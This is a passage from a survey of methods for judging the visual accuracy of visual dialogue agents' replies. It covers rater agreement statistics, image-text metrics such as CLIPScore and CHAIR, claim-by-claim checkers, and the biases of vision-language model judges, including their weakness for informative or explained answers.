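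Several raters are useful only if researchers report how far they agree, and the choice of statistic matters. Suppose two raters check 100 replies and each marks five as wrong, but only two of those are the same. They agree on 94 replies. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if two raters each marked 5% of replies at random. Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on whether a reply contains any error with a different statistic, which is less affected by how rare errors are. With two possible verdicts, this statistic is about $1 - 2 \times 0.06 = 0.88$ for the same ratings. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the second might not guess that, of the eight replies marked by either rater, two were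 marked by both.

Agreement between raters doesn't guarantee accuracy either. For the French replies, Chuklin and colleagues report a high kappa of 0.77 on accuracy, yet all three raters passed the reply without Amsterdam. In the text track of the seventh challenge, agreement on relevance was only 0.39, even after the organisers replaced raters who were not doing the task properly.

Control items address this problem, because the researcher knows the right verdict. Off-topic replies catch raters who aren't paying attention, but they are too easy to show whether someone would notice a wrong color. Replies with planted visual errors can show that, and they also allow a correction. If raters catch a share $d$ of the planted errors and wrongly mark a share $f$ of replies known to be true, and they mark a share $r$ of an agent's replies, then the agent's real error rate is roughly

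$$e = \frac{r - f}{d - f}$$

If raters catch 70% of planted errors, wrongly mark 5% of true replies and mark 18% of an agent's replies, the agent's estimated error rate is (0.18 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or 20%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's own in difficulty and wording. Because raters catch fewer errors when the wording is assertive, a fair comparison of two agents needs a separate detection rate $d$ for each, measured on errors planted in that agent's replies.

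Human rating takes time and money. Mickus and colleagues recruited 12 annotators for each language, paid them about €15 an hour, and had each of them check around 1,250 replies over a month. If one judgement takes two minutes, three raters would need 171 hours in total to judge the 1,710 test replies of a single AVSD agent, at a cost of about €2,600 before training and control items. A random sample of 300 replies would cost about €450 and, with no other source of error, would estimate an error rate of 20% to within about five percentage points. Showing raters several agents' replies to the same question together would save them from rewatching the video.

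### Why people remain the standard

Other people found the errors that raters missed in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, so its results are evidence more against hurried ratings with vague instructions than against human judgement in general. A person who sees the red umbrella can accept "it's red", "she has a red one" or "crimson, I think" without a list of approved answers. *EvalAI* (2019) gives the same reason for using people. It describes a platform that connects crowdworkers with a visual dialogue agent in live conversation, and adds that cost and the lack of shared infrastructure have kept such evaluations rare and hard to compare.

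Automatic metrics can't simply replace these ratings, because researchers use human ratings to decide whether the metrics work. If raters overlook the blue umbrella and give the reply a 5, a metric that also gives it a high score will match the ratings better than one that detects the error and gives it a low score. Evidence that a metric detects visual errors therefore has to come from raters who saw the picture and graded correctness separately, as the VDAct annotators did.

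## Do measures that compare the reply with the picture do better?

An automatic measure that takes the picture as input might be able to judge a reply without reference answers, as a person can. Researchers designed the older measures of this kind for captions, which make sense on their own, unlike most replies in a conversation. Some measure how similar a text is to an image, and others check whether the objects mentioned in the text appear in the image.

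### Similarity between image and text

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a single vector. It learned from 400 million captioned images to give matching images and texts similar vectors. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used it as a metric. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the vector for the image and $\mathbf{c}$ the vector for the caption, then

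$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}),\, 0)$$

The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale, because the cosines they observed ran from about 0 to 0.4. A cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75. The variant RefCLIPScore also uses reference captions $\mathbf{r}$. It is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's similarity to the closest reference, so it is low if either is low:

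$$\text{RefCLIPScore} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}, \qquad a = \text{CLIPScore}, \quad b = \max\left(\max_{\mathbf{r}} \cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{r}),\, 0\right)$$

The first three columns below give each metric's Kendall correlation with people's judgements of single captions, on three datasets. The last two show how often each metric scored a true caption above a copy with one wrong object, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". Random guessing would give 50%.

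| Metric | Flickr8K, expert grades | Flickr8K, crowd votes | Composite | Wrong object, 1 reference | Wrong object, 4 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 66.5% | 82.6% |
| CIDEr | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| SPICE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| CLIPScore | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 91.0% | 92.6% |

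CLIPScore matched human judgments more closely than the older metrics did, without using any references. But CIDEr was better at detecting wrong objects once it had four references.

Some of the agreement with human judgment comes from easy cases. On a set of caption pairs, CLIPScore matched people's choice 99% of the time when one caption was wrong for the image, but only 70% of the time when both were machine-written captions of that image. The figures for CIDEr were 98% and 65%. Most comparisons between competent agents are like the second case.

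CLIPScore also does poorly when the picture doesn't contain the answer. For captions of news photographs, it matched people's choices 65% of the time, compared with 91% for BLEU-4. The raters chose the caption closer to the published one, which favors BLEU, but the published captions were also full of names that no one could work out from the image.

### Checking which objects are there

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, took a narrower approach. Their metric, CHAIR, looks for mentions of 80 kinds of object, using a list of synonyms, and compares them with the objects that annotators outlined in the image or that people named in reference captions. It has a per-object and a per-sentence form:

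$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{objects mentioned that are not in the image}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with at least one such object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

In one example, a model described a woman "talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. One of the three objects in the caption was invented, so its CHAIR$_i$ was 0.33. Another model's caption left out the bench and had no mistakes, but it scored 0.54 on CIDEr, while the false caption scored 0.87.

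When researchers trained five captioning networks to maximise CIDEr, the score rose for all five, but the share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the picture rose for three and fell for only one. For the TopDown network, CIDEr (multiplied by 100) rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while that share rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. Across individual captions from three networks, the correlation between standard metrics and the absence of invented objects ranged from 0.17 to 0.32. SPICE had the highest correlation for each network.

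CHAIR captures something that the text metrics miss, since adding 1 − CHAIR$_i$ to CIDEr raised the correlation with people's ratings from 0.28 to 0.32. Rohrbach and colleagues also found that models that invented more objects tended to make the mistakes a language model would make without the image, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli. This suggests that these models relied only weakly on the image, as well as being inaccurate.

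But CHAIR checks only objects. If the picture contains a woman and an umbrella, "The woman is holding a blue umbrella" gets a perfect score of zero, even if the umbrella is red or someone else is holding it. Researchers still use CHAIR, mostly on long descriptions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to models' detailed image descriptions. *NOAH* (2025) extends the idea to video by having a language model count invented and omitted events.

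Two variants replace the fixed yes-or-no check with a degree of similarity. VIFIDEL, by Madhyastha and colleagues, compares the labels of the objects in an image with the words of a description. It computes the Word Mover's Distance (WMD), the smallest total distance that the word vectors would have to move to turn one list into the other, and uses $e^{-\text{WMD}}$ as the score. In 68% to 69% of pairs of machine-written captions, VIFIDEL gave the higher score to the caption people preferred, without using references. SPICE did so in 65% of pairs with one reference. However, a bare list of the objects in the image would also score well on VIFIDEL.

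GROOViST (Surikuchi, Pezzelle and Fernández, 2023) measures how well a story matches the sequence of pictures it describes. It uses CLIP to find the best-matching image region for each noun phrase, and phrases that match worse than average lower the story's score. It gives concrete words more weight than abstract ones like "time". Because it searches all the pictures, its scores matched people's judgments better than CLIPScore's did when a story mentioned things earlier or later than they appeared. But it ignores verbs, so it can't detect when a story wrongly says that someone is standing.

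### From captions to conversation

Suppose a photograph shows a woman standing at a kitchen counter with two cups on it. The left cup is full, and there is no dog. An agent answers four questions correctly.

| Question and true reply | CLIPScore | CHAIR | VIFIDEL and GROOViST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she standing? "yes" | same score whatever the question | no listed object, so no error | nothing to match |
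| How many cups are there? "two" | no way to tell two of what | no listed object, so no error | nothing useful to match |
| Which cup is full? "the one on the left" | no way to tell what "one" means | no listed object, so no error | only vague phrases to match |
| Is there a dog? "no, there isn't a dog" | probably low, as no dog is visible | one invented object out of one | low, as no dog is visible |

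CHAIR would detect no errors in the first three replies even if they were false. An agent that answered "yes" to every question would have a CHAIR$_s$ of zero. VisDial answers are so short that a great many would pass whether or not they were true.

The last row is worse, because the measures score a false denial higher than a true one. The reply is true, but CHAIR counts a hallucination because the reply contains the word "dog" and the image contains no dog. If there were a dog, the same reply would be false and CHAIR would count no hallucination. The other three measures would probably also score the false denial higher.

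One remedy is to merge the question and the reply into a statement, such as "there are two cups on the counter". CHAIR then has an object to check, but it would also accept "there are five cups on the counter", and it would still count "there is no dog" as an error even when it is true. CLIPScore would have the relevant words to compare with the image, but whether this makes its scores more accurate needs to be tested.

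### Position, number and which color belongs to what

In *BEiTScore*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) tested CLIPScore and their own metric, also called BEiTScore, on SugarCrepe and VALSE, two collections that pair a true caption with one that differs in a single respect. The table shows how often each metric scored the true caption higher; guessing would give 50%. The BEiTScore results are for its larger version.

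| What is wrong in the false caption | CLIPScore | BEiTScore |
|---|---|---|
| A different object | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| A different attribute | 82.6% | 89.0% |
| Attributes swapped between objects | 68.0% | 94.0% |
| Two objects swapped | 61.2% | 88.6% |
| A wrong number | 64.2% | 85.7% |
| A wrong spatial relation | 60.6% | 86.7% |
| Who does what to whom | 59.8% | 93.9% |

CLIPScore is good at detecting when a caption mentions the wrong thing, but it is not much better than guessing on counts, positions and roles. Replies such as "two" and "the one on the left" depend on these details. In Winoground, two captions contain the same words in a different order, and each must be matched to its own image. CLIPScore got all the matches right in 8.5% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people.

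Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, explains why a model like CLIP confuses "a red car and a blue dog" with "a blue car and a red dog". There is no mathematical obstacle to giving the two captions different vectors. But training consists of telling the right caption from wrong ones, and the wrong ones hardly ever contain the same words. Let $\pi$ be the share of training comparisons in which the wrong caption is a swapped version of the right one, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ the share in which a random caption happens to have the same words. In a simplified version of CLIP's training, a model that tracks which color belongs to what can reduce its average loss, compared with one that ignores this, by at most

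$$(\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}}) \log 2$$

plus a term that is tiny if the other comparisons are easy. If one comparison in 10,000 is of this kind, the most there is to gain is 0.00007, while guessing costs 0.69 per comparison. Training therefore gives the model almost no reason to learn the difference.

BEiTScore uses a network that processes image and text together instead of reducing each to a vector first. Gomes and colleagues trained it on captions with planted errors, then on human ratings. Even when trained without the planted errors, it scored 89.6% on swapped attributes, so most of its advantage there seems to come from the joint processing or from the network's earlier training on visual question answering.

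The planted errors helped more with spotting wrong objects, raising average precision (how well scores separate true captions from false ones) from 72.5% to 87.3%. Yet agreement with human ratings rose by no more than 0.024 on any of six datasets, and on one it didn't change. A metric can therefore become much better at catching visual errors while the correlations researchers usually report barely change.

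CLIP also cuts text off after 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When Gomes and colleagues put the errors beyond that point, CLIPScore always gave the true caption and the one with errors the same score. The cutoff won't affect two-word replies, but it could affect the long answers that current models often write.

### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on replies like "no, there isn't a dog". In its test, CLIP had to choose the correct one of four descriptions of an image. On one dataset, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the correct description described what was in the image, but 3% of the time when it described what was missing. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

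A score that low means CLIP was making a consistent mistake. For a picture with a cat but no dog, the right choice might be "This image does not include a dog" and a wrong choice might be "This image does not include a cat". CLIP gives "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same vector, so the sentence about the cat matches the picture better. Larger versions and newer models of the same type did no better.

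Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, report that CLIP-like models still typically fail on negation. However, they found a direction in CLIP's vector space that corresponds to negation and could use it to improve the model's behavior without retraining. They used vision-language models as judges because these usually handle simple yes-or-no questions about an image well.

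### Ten ways to make a description worse

Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) tested reference-free metrics more broadly in *ContextRef*. They took 204 Wikipedia images with their descriptions and the surrounding article text, and altered each example in up to ten ways that should lower its score. The table compares a version of CLIPScore that also takes the article into account with Frozen, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the description given the image and the article. Each figure is the share of test descriptions whose score fell.

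| Change | CLIP | CLIP after tuning | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of another image | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Article text from another image | 44% | 49% | 59% |
| Words in random order | 68% | 92% | 100% |
| Wrong names or dates | 76% | 81% | 86% |
| Wrong colors, clothes or ages | 89% | 89% | 71% |
| Stray object pasted into the image | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Second half invented by a language model | 78% | 90% | 61% |
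| Extra sentence invented by a language model | 66% | 100% | 2% |
| Irrelevant extra sentence | 81% | 100% | 2% |
| Whole description repeated | 66% | 100% | 0% |

Both metrics correlated at roughly 0.4 with people's overall ratings, but these checks showed differences between them. Frozen never gave a lower score to a description that said everything twice, because repeated text is easy to predict. CLIP was much better at detecting mismatches with the image. Its scores also matched the ratings people gave after seeing the image more closely than those they gave before, mainly because of descriptions that turned out to be inaccurate, which is good evidence that CLIP measures something about accuracy.

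Tuning CLIP on the altered descriptions and the human ratings fixed most of its failures, although its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.30. The test set had only about 40 descriptions, so small differences in the table mean little. The tuned model still handled context poorly, though. Its score fell for only about half the descriptions when the article text belonged to another image. Context matters even more in a conversation, where "two" may be a good answer to one question and make no sense as an answer to the next. CLIPScore also failed to predict success in a picture game discussed later.

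### Checking one claim at a time

A newer approach splits a reply into single claims, which a vision-language model can then check against the image without a reference answer. *IntroConformal* (2026) instructs a language model to put one fact in each claim, replace words like "it" with what they refer to, and leave out opinions such as "a serene backdrop". The model would turn "She has a red one" into "the woman has an umbrella" and "the woman's umbrella is red", provided it also receives the question.

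The method in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (2025) suits conversation better than the earlier measures do. It turns claims into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a truck?", and leaves a user's question as it is if it already has that form. To check a reply such as "yes" or "no, there isn't a dog", the checker only has to answer the user's question itself and compare the two answers.

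The instructions in *IntroConformal* remove hedges, so "it might be a dog" becomes "it is a dog", and an agent gets no credit for admitting doubt. These measures also need a rule for claims that go beyond the image. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to accept "this is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower was in the background, and an automatic checker would need similar judgement.

How the verdicts are combined also matters. Suppose an agent is asked whether the woman is standing and wrongly replies, "No, she's sitting at a wooden counter". If she is at a wooden counter, two of the three claims are true, and the reply scores 67% despite getting the answer wrong. The claim that answers the question should therefore have its own score.

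Splitting a reply into claims works fairly well. In *OmniHallu* (2026), GPT-4.1 extracted 92% of the claims that people had identified in 300 samples, but errors in the claims it missed go unnoticed. Three vision-language models then vote on whether each claim about an attribute, relation or event is true. If each were right 85% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time, but models that share a weakness will often be wrong together.

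For images, *Painting with Words* (2025) reports that its unit-by-unit score, DCScore, agreed with people better than any other caption metric it compared. DCScore's ranking of whole models had a correlation of 0.90 with a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Those votes reflect general preference, so the correlation doesn't show how often DCScore is right about a single claim.

Agreement with human judgement is lower for video. *DualFact+* (2026) checks facts in descriptions of step-by-step activities and compares the results with people's judgements of factual correctness. The best Spearman correlation was 0.43 when it checked facts against a caption, but 0.28 when it checked the same type of fact against the video. The video correlation was lower partly because the scores varied little. People judged 84% of the facts correct when they used the video, and nearly all the automatic scores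 were high too.

Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026), in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, avoided that problem by testing methods on 2,000 pairs of statements. Each pair has a true and a false statement about the same video, differing in one detail. A method succeeds only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the false one, so flipping a coin for each statement would succeed 25% of the time.

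| Method | Accepts true | Rejects false | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-S (similarity) | 47.8% | 56.9% | 7.3% |
| EMScore (similarity) | 66.6% | 37.1% | 6.5% |
| FIFA (claim by claim) | 44.3% | 88.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (whole statement) | 98.3% | 84.6% | 83.6% |

PAC-S and EMScore, which are related to CLIPScore, did worse than random guessing because they gave both statements the same verdict about 90% of the time. Neither takes the order of events into account, and both failed on every caption that got the order wrong. They did poorly partly because they had to give a verdict instead of a score. In the few cases where PAC-S gave the two statements different verdicts, it was right nearly three-quarters of the time.

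FIFA, which splits statements into facts and checks them separately, is much better at rejecting false statements, but it also rejects more than half of the true ones, perhaps partly because errors accumulate. If a statement contains four facts and the checker correctly accepts each one 82% of the time, all four will pass only 45% of the time. FIFA's success varied with the type of error, from 64% for miscounts in answers to 7% for camera movements in captions. Gemini-3-Flash, a general vision-language model that judged each statement as a whole, did far better overall but fell to 56% on captions that misdescribed an action.

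## Can a language or vision-language model judge visual accuracy?

Gemini-3-Flash separated true statements about a video from false ones far better than the purpose-built methods did, and researchers increasingly use general models like it to grade replies. A model judge follows instructions to grade a reply or pick the better of two. Some judges receive only text, usually the question, the reference answer and the reply, while others also receive the image.

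In principle, the two kinds of model can catch different errors. Suppose again that a woman is holding a red umbrella, this time with a metal handle, and someone asks what color the umbrella is. Unless stated otherwise, the reference answer is "the woman is holding a red umbrella".

| Reply | Judge with the reference only | Judge with the image only |
|---|---|---|
| "she has a red one" | can accept it | can accept it |
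| "she has a blue one" | can reject it | can reject it |
| "a red one with a wooden handle" | can't check the handle | can reject it |
| "it's red", when the reference wrongly says blue | will probably reject it | can accept it |

A judge that reads only text can check a reply only against what the reference answer mentions, which in VisDial is very little. If the judge also has the image, it can check details the reference leaves out, but it has to see those details correctly and give the image more weight than the reply's description.

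### Judging from the reference answer

*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) introduced LAVE, the text-only judge that did well on VDAct, for single questions about images. The prompt contains eight worked examples, and the language model's rating of 1, 2 or 3 becomes a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If a question has many reference answers, LAVE ignores any that are less than a quarter as frequent as the most common one.

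To test LAVE, Mañas and colleagues had crowd workers mark about 22,000 answers as correct or incorrect, with five workers per answer. The workers saw the image but no reference answer, so unlike the VDAct raters, they couldn't check a reply against one. The table gives Spearman correlations with their verdicts. BLIP-2 was a general model used without training on either dataset, while BLIP was an older model fine-tuned on a different dataset from the one in the table.

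| Metric | All answers | BLIP-2, ten references | BLIP-2, one reference | BLIP, ten references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| METEOR | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| CIDEr | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| LAVE with GPT-3.5 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

LAVE's lead over CIDEr is modest overall but larger when there is only one reference. The lead disappears for BLIP, whose answers were wrong more often. LAVE is good at recognizing correct answers whose wording differs from the references, but it sometimes accepts wrong answers too. For example, it accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?"

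Adding a human-written description of the image raised the overall correlation of one version of LAVE only from 0.667 to 0.669. A general description often leaves out the detail needed to answer a question, which may be why VDEval gained more from its detailed summary of events.

### Do judges that receive the image use it?

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, ran a blind baseline on the judges. They measured how often each judge picked the reply that people had chosen as better, using 7,756 pairs of replies to questions about images. Random guessing would match people's choice half the time.

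| Judge | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% |

On a harder set of 1,247 pairs, the image added two to four points. As with blind agents, this small difference could mean that the judges made little use of the image or that the better reply was often recognizable from the text alone.

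Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, reduced this ambiguity by keeping the reply the same and changing what the judge received with it. They had 26 models grade replies from 1 to 10, using 1,804 samples with questions written to require the image. If $y$ is the original grade and $\hat{y}$ the grade after a change that should lower it, their measure is the average of

$$\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}$$

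over all replies with an original grade above 1. A fall from 9 to 5 gives 4/8, or 0.5, and a fall to the lowest possible grade gives 1.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
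| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

GPT-5.1 deducted only a fifth of the available points when it had neither the question nor the image and so couldn't tell whether the reply was right. When Lee and colleagues swapped the question for an unrelated one, the average deduction was 0.98 of the available points. Judges almost always noticed when a reply didn't fit the question, but many missed it when a reply didn't fit the image.

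Four further changes, such as adding a caption or slightly altering the image's appearance, should not have affected the grade. On average, they shifted grades by 10% to 17% of the largest possible change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, slightly altering the image had at least as much effect as replacing it with a black rectangle.

Requiring a number when the image is black is a little unfair, because the right response may be to decline. Lee and colleagues therefore let three judges answer "N/A". The judges did so for between 6% and 26% of the samples, and the overall results for the rest changed little. But leaving out those samples gives a judge no credit for declining, even though declining is arguably correct.

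### Detail and explanations

Zou and colleagues suspected that the verdict often depends less on the image than on how much information a reply contains. They had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which reply in each pair was more helpful, relevant and detailed. People who did the same for a sample of pairs agreed with GPT-4o more than 90% of the time.

People preferred the more informative reply in about two thirds of the pairs, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, agreed with them on 85.3% of those. In the other third, where people preferred the less informative reply, GPT-4o agreed only 26.3% of the time, much less often than it would have by guessing. Zou and colleagues call the difference between these two rates informativeness bias. It was 59 points for GPT-4o and 41 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-4o's agreement rates imply that it picked the more informative reply in about 82% of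 all pairs, compared with 68% for people.

A model acting as judge compared two replies to a question about the name of a park in a photograph that didn't show the name. In one reply, the name was correctly described as not visible. The other reply contained an invented name and the claim that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the reply with the invented name, but when the same model was given the question to answer, it correctly replied that the image didn't give the name.

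Length explains part of the bias. When Zou and colleagues padded the shorter reply without adding information, GPT-4o's gap fell from 59 to 45 points. People may prefer a less informative reply for reasons other than visual accuracy, such as brevity, so the 26.3% isn't a detection rate for visual errors. The annotators also made mistakes, as did the crowdworkers who were lenient toward assertive text. In one pair, the annotators preferred a reply that counted 27 flags over one that said there were too many to count, although the photograph clearly showed many more than 27. Zou and colleagues corrected such labels by hand before running their tests.

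*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems by keeping the image, question and answer fixed and varying only the explanation given for the answer. Its main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly, and wrote explanations of 80 to 100 words. Fourteen judges saw the image but no reference answer. The table shows results averaged across the judges.

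| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about a different item | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Model judges rejected wrong answers less often when the answers came with ordinary justifications, and the drop was as large as with arguments built on techniques such as flattery and threats. Filler with no specific content didn't have this effect, so extra text alone isn't the cause.

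Explanations also made judges reject fewer right answers. Signal detection theory can show whether the judges became worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to accept. Let $C$ be the share of wrong answers rejected, $I$ the share of right answers rejected, and $z$ the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(C) - z(I), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(C) + z(I)\right]$$

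$d'$ measures how well the judge separates right from wrong answers, and a lower $c$ means it accepts answers more readily. Calculated from the averages in the table, $d'$ rises from 0.54 to 0.61 with a plain justification, and $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and found a clear average shift in $c$ but no clear change in $d'$.

This shift can make an agent seem more accurate than it is. If an agent answers 20% of questions wrongly, a judge with these average rates would reject 27% of its bare answers, but only 16% if each came with a plain justification. Combining the answer and explanation in a single text, as conversational replies usually do, made the effect on ratings even larger.

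The judges differed greatly, which the averages don't show. With a plain justification, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 18% of wrong answers instead of 41%, and GPT-5.4 rejected 27% instead of 35%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 68% instead of 62%. The rejection rates would probably be higher for obvious errors or with more reasoning, because the wrong answers were a capable model's own mistakes and all of the proprietary models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The judges did use the images. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, $d'$ fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation.

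### Failing to see the error, or seeing it and rewarding it

A judge that accepts a reply calling the umbrella blue may have misidentified the color, or it may give the right color when asked directly and still grade the false reply highly. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested for both problems in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They copied correct replies, changing a visual detail such as a color, number or position but keeping the reasoning intact. If the judge didn't score the original above the copy, they checked whether the judge could itself answer the question about the image.

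| Judge | Ranks the pair correctly | Error, and fails the direct question | Error, but passes the direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

Each judge answered the direct question correctly in more than half of the cases it misjudged, so better visual perception alone would not be enough to fix those errors. The split is approximate because a model can answer the question correctly and still misperceive the altered detail. These models are also small, and the proportions could differ in larger ones.

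When a copy contained faulty reasoning as well as a visual error, the judges' accuracy rose by more than ten points. A benchmark whose bad replies contain both errors can therefore make a judge look better at checking images than it is.

Cai and colleagues' results on a separate set of easy questions support the same conclusion. The 14 judges answered 93% of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only about 77% when the answers came with a persuasive explanation.

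### How this differs from the failure of overlap metrics

Overlap metrics and model judges can both reward a fluent false reply, but for different reasons. BLEU gives the false reply "the woman is holding a blue umbrella" a score of 0.64 because most of its words match the reference answer. If the agent adds "and you can see its color clearly against the grey sky", the score drops to 0.21 because the new words add no matches. The same addition may raise the grade from a judge that sees the image, because it sounds like evidence for the false color.

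An overlap metric therefore favors agents whose wording resembles the references, while a model judge tends to favor agents that elaborate and justify their answers. Averaging over more replies removes neither bias. Using both methods would not necessarily cancel the biases out, because an agent fine-tuned on long, explanatory reference answers could benefit from both.

The bias toward explanations probably matters more for the paragraphs that general vision-language models often write than for the two-word answers in VisDial, which are too short to contain explanations.

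### Judging summaries of conversations

Most of these studies use isolated questions. *MDSEval* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) is closer to dialogue because it uses 198 conversations in which people share images. Four vision-language models wrote five summaries of each conversation, and about three trained annotators graded each summary. The model judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-flash, Qwen-vl-max and LLaVA-Critic, which was trained specifically for judging.

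The judges agreed very poorly with people. Their ratings of how well a summary covered the important visual information had Spearman correlations with human ratings of only 0.02 to 0.20, depending on the judge and prompt. When the general models chose which of two summaries covered this information better, they agreed with people 56% to 64% of the time. The judges gave most summaries a 4 out of 5. Gemini-1.5-flash tended to choose the first summary in a pair, and Qwen-vl-max the second.

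Annotators also labelled each summary as faithful, unfaithful to the text, unfaithful to the image, or unfaithful to both. Liu and colleagues scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct verdicts for each label, averaged over the four labels. The judges got between 22% and 30%, while always answering "faithful" would get 25%.

These models date from 2024, and most were small or inexpensive even then. The summaries all came from capable models, so there were few easy comparisons. The human grades were probably noisy too. Liu and colleagues counted two annotators as agreeing if their grades were within one point, and annotators agreed at least 75% of the time. But two people picking at random among 3, 4 and 5 would agree 78% of the time by that standard. Even a perfect judge might therefore have correlated poorly with some of these grades.

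### What the repairs achieve

As a first remedy, Zou and colleagues had the judge answer the question itself and then compare both replies with its own answer. GPT-4o's agreement with people fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.1%. It now penalized true details missing from its own answer, just as a text-only judge penalizes true details missing from a short reference.

The BIRCH method avoids this by starting from the replies. The judge corrects each one against the image, merges the corrected versions into a single text, and compares the original replies with that text. In the park example, the merged text would say that the name isn't visible. The table compares BIRCH's results with those of two other repairs.

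| Repair and judge | What was measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRCH, GPT-4o | agreement with people, all pairs | 66.5% | 75.8% |
| BIRCH, GPT-4o | agreement when people preferred the less informative reply | 26.3% | 45.3% |
| Training on altered replies, Flex-Judge-VL-7B | correct reply ranked above altered copy | 76.6% | 85.7% |
| Training on altered replies, Flex-Judge-VL-7B | agreement with people, ties left out | 62.3% | 64.5% |
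| Instructions to inspect each input, Qwen3-VL-8B | MM-JudgeBias average, out of 1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

BIRCH gives a large improvement with one additional pass through the model, which roughly doubled the time per pair. But GPT-4o was still wrong more often than right when people preferred the less informative reply. The correction step can also miss errors. One reply gave 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million, and the mistake remained in the merged text.

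Park and colleagues trained their judge on about 3,000 sets of three replies: a correct one, a copy with a visual error, and a copy with both a visual error and faulty reasoning. They rewarded the judge for ranking the replies in that order. This training cut the judge's error rate on altered copies from 23.5% to 14.3%, but raised its agreement with people on an ordinary benchmark by only about two points. Training BEiTScore on planted errors also improved detection much more than agreement with human ratings.

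Changing the prompt takes fewer resources, but its effects are less predictable. Lee and colleagues improved GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B by instructing them to examine the question, image and reply in turn before grading, while LLaVA-Critic-7B hardly benefited. Cai and colleagues told judges to be conservative about accepting an answer, which made them reject wrong answers a quarter more often on average. Gemma 3-12B improved by 23 percentage points, but InternVL3.5-8B got one point worse.

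### Why use a model judge at all?

Model judges are better than the alternatives. On both VDAct and CUS-QA, they agreed with human judgments much more closely than overlap metrics did, and CLIPScore is weak on counts and positions. A model judge can also use the question and the earlier conversation to work out what "two" or "the one on the left" refers to.

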